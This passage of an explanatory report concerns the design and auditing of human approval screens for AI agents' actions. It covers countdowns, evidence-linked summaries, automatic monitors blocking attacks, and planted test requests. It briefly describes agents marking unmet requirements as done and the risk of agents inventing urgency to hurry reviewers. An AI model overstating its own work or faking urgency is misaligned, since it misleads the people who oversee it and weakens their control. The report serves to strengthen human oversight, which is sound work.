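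The summary did not help when a violation depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the summary. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

The median decision with the summary took 33 seconds, so a 30-second limit would interrupt at least half of these decisions. The table assumes that it interrupts exactly half, and that people approve the usual share of the requests they finish reviewing.

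| What happens with a 30-second limit | Harmful actions that run | Sound actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished requests go ahead | 62% | 93% |
| The system refuses unfinished requests | 12% | 43% |
| People hurry, and do as well on those requests as with the plain prompt | 40% | 89% |
| No limit | 24% | 86% |

If requests left unfinished at the deadline went ahead, more harmful actions would run than with a plain prompt and no deadline. Refusing those requests automatically would stop most harmful actions but also more than half of the sound ones. The third row is a guess about how well people who speed up would do, and they could do better or worse. Hossain and colleagues did not test any deadline.

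Hurried reviewers may also depend more on the summary being right. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, when wrong advice overturned an expert's correct estimate, average reliance on the AI was 0.65 with a countdown and 0.58 without one. Each figure comes from only 19 cases, so the difference is a reason to test countdowns with mistaken summaries but doesn't prove that the combination is dangerous.

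Software can make some decisions for reviewers. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitoring program behind the summary to block actions automatically, in tests with two agents. Out of 120 attacks on each agent, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 on one and from 58 to 7 on the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. The monitor distinguishes "violation" from "unknown", so a designer could block clear violations automatically and send reviewers only the cases where evidence is missing, which would give them more time for each.

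A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched people check the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants found the agent's long record of steps tiresome and missed small errors that had real effects. One participant believed a log that listed three items in an online order, although the browser showed only two.

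The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In the final test, 12 people used the old display and the new one to judge finished work. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
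| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy improved from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the harmful approval rate stayed at 46%. The two additional correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting correct answers.

Higher confidence matters because someone who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague or look again. The green check marks may have raised confidence. They appeared beside requirements the agent believed it had met, even when it was wrong. But the new display changed several things at once, and 12 people are too few for firm conclusions. Both displays had a five-minute timer that turned red, so the study can't show what effect the timer had.

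### Should an agent's own urgency rating appear?

The check marks show the risk of displaying an agent's assessment of its own work. An agent's claim that a request is urgent carries the same risk, and the agent can finish its task sooner if the reviewer believes it. Some claims about time don't depend on the agent's judgement, because software can read a certificate's expiry date or the free space on a disk. An "urgent" label is the agent's opinion and should be shown only if those labels are calibrated.

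A company could test an agent's urgency labels by collecting 200 requests marked "needed within the hour" and finding out how often an hour's delay would have done harm. If it would have done harm in 20 cases, the label is right 10% of the time. But when reviewers approve such requests immediately, nobody learns whether a delay would have done harm. To find out, the company could hold a random sample of low-stakes requests for an hour and record what happens.

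If the agent gives a probability, the Brier score measures how good its estimates are. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A confident estimate of 90% adds only 0.01 to the average when it is right but 0.81 when it is wrong. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score for reviewers' confidence in their own decisions, which improved from 0.21 with the plain prompt to 0.14 with the linked summary. The same measure would work for an agent's estimates of urgency.

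A severity rating can also do well in a test and badly in use. About 96% of the flags from Hossain and colleagues' monitor were right when half of the actions were violations, but only about 2% would be right if one action in 1,000 were a violation. A company should therefore test a severity rating on the mix of requests its reviewers see.

None of these experiments measured whether a language model is right when it calls something urgent. Until a company has tested its own agent, it is safer to show the deadline and its source, and leave out the agent's descriptions such as "urgent". Using untested ratings only to sort the queue is still risky, because by the formula in Turan's simulation, a badly ordered queue would let through about twice as many dangerous actions as a well-ordered one.

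### A worked approval screen

The request to send report.csv originally had a red "URGENT" label, a risk score of 82 and a 30-second countdown. The same request could look like this:

> **Your instruction:** "Summary totals only."
> **Proposed action:** Email report.csv to the auditor.
> **Effect:** The auditor would receive raw invoice rows, which the agent copied into the file at step 3. (Open step 3)
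> **Severity:** Confidential data would leave the company, and nobody could recall it.
> **Deadline:** Tomorrow at 17:00.
> **Source of the deadline:** The auditor's email. (Open email)
> **Cost of waiting:** None until the deadline. After that, the audit moves to next week.
> **If nobody answers:** The file stays unsent and this request stays open.
> Send / Refuse / Change the file

The reviewer can now see that the file is dangerous to send and that there is no hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that many prompts show a command instead of its effect on the user's files, so the "Effect" line may be the most useful addition. Some of these choices have stronger evidence than others.

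| Choice | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action, original instruction and linked effect | Tested on approvals | Hossain and colleagues found fewer harmful approvals, but did not test each part separately |
| Severity separate from the deadline | Borrowed | Public warnings have separate fields for severity and urgency |
| A button to change the file | Borrowed | Doctors more often heed drug alerts that they can resolve by changing a dose |
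| A clock time instead of a countdown | Untested | Timers without a real limit made people hurry and overrely on AI in the medicine puzzles |
| Source of the deadline | Untested | It should help people recognise invented deadlines |
| Cost of waiting | Untested | It should show whether a label is a reason to approve or to refuse |
| A stated expiry default | Untested | Some products proceed after a timer runs out, so users may guess wrongly |

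Descriptions of severity in particular need testing, because even an accurate, readable one may fail to change what people do. When van der Sijs's hospital added a description of severity to its drug alerts, doctors overrode more of them.

The screen also takes more than 20 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, not counting the two links. Showing all of it for every file edit would waste reviewers' time and train them to skip it. A designer could show the full screen only for actions that are hard to undo and let the system run harmless ones without asking.

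In a real emergency, a reversible step can give the reviewer more time. If a disk will fill in four minutes and the agent wants to delete old logs, the screen could offer to move them to another disk first. The system would then keep running while someone checks whether the logs matter. Bomber crews did something similar in 1980 when they started their engines while staff checked a missile warning. If no reversible step exists, the company should decide in advance what happens if time runs out before anyone answers, because four minutes leaves a reviewer little time to work out the right policy.

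### Auditing the reviewers and the screen

The law may require some companies to show that human review works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what it does. An agent that only edits a programmer's files would not usually count as high-risk.

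The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose a more testable standard for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Under their draft, a bank's claim about an agent's independence would fail if the approval logs showed that people accept requests reflexively. The bank would also have to retest after some changes, such as a new model or new tools.

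A reviewer may approve a request quickly because it is familiar, so speed alone doesn't prove that the reviewer approved it reflexively. An auditor should look at requests the reviewer has not seen before, and record which links the reviewer opened and how long the decision took.

Planted test requests provide better evidence because the auditor knows the right answer. Anthropic's trial used one planted command for each tester. A company could do the same in daily work if the software intercepts the action, so that approving it does no damage. The company should tell reviewers about the tests, but not when they will happen. It also needs to plant requests that look odd but should be approved, or a reviewer could pass by refusing anything unfamiliar.

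The number of tests determines how much an audit can show. If reviewers approve a share H of n planted harmful requests, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/n]

With 100 tests and a harmful approval rate of 25%, the margin of error is plus or minus 8.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 290 tests, or more than three months of testing with 20 reviewers who each get one test a week. Even if reviewers catch all of 60 planted requests, the true harmful approval rate could still be about 5%. More frequent tests would give faster answers, but reviewers who see a harmful request every day will be warier than those who see one a year.

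Auditors should test the approval screen as well as the reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend studying deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether reviewers open the evidence and notice the problem. Auditors could test urgency the same way, by planting both harmful and sound requests and randomly giving each a genuine deadline, an invented one or none. If invented deadlines increase approvals of harmful requests as much as genuine ones do, reviewers are not using the information about where the deadline came from, and the designer needs to change how the screen presents it.
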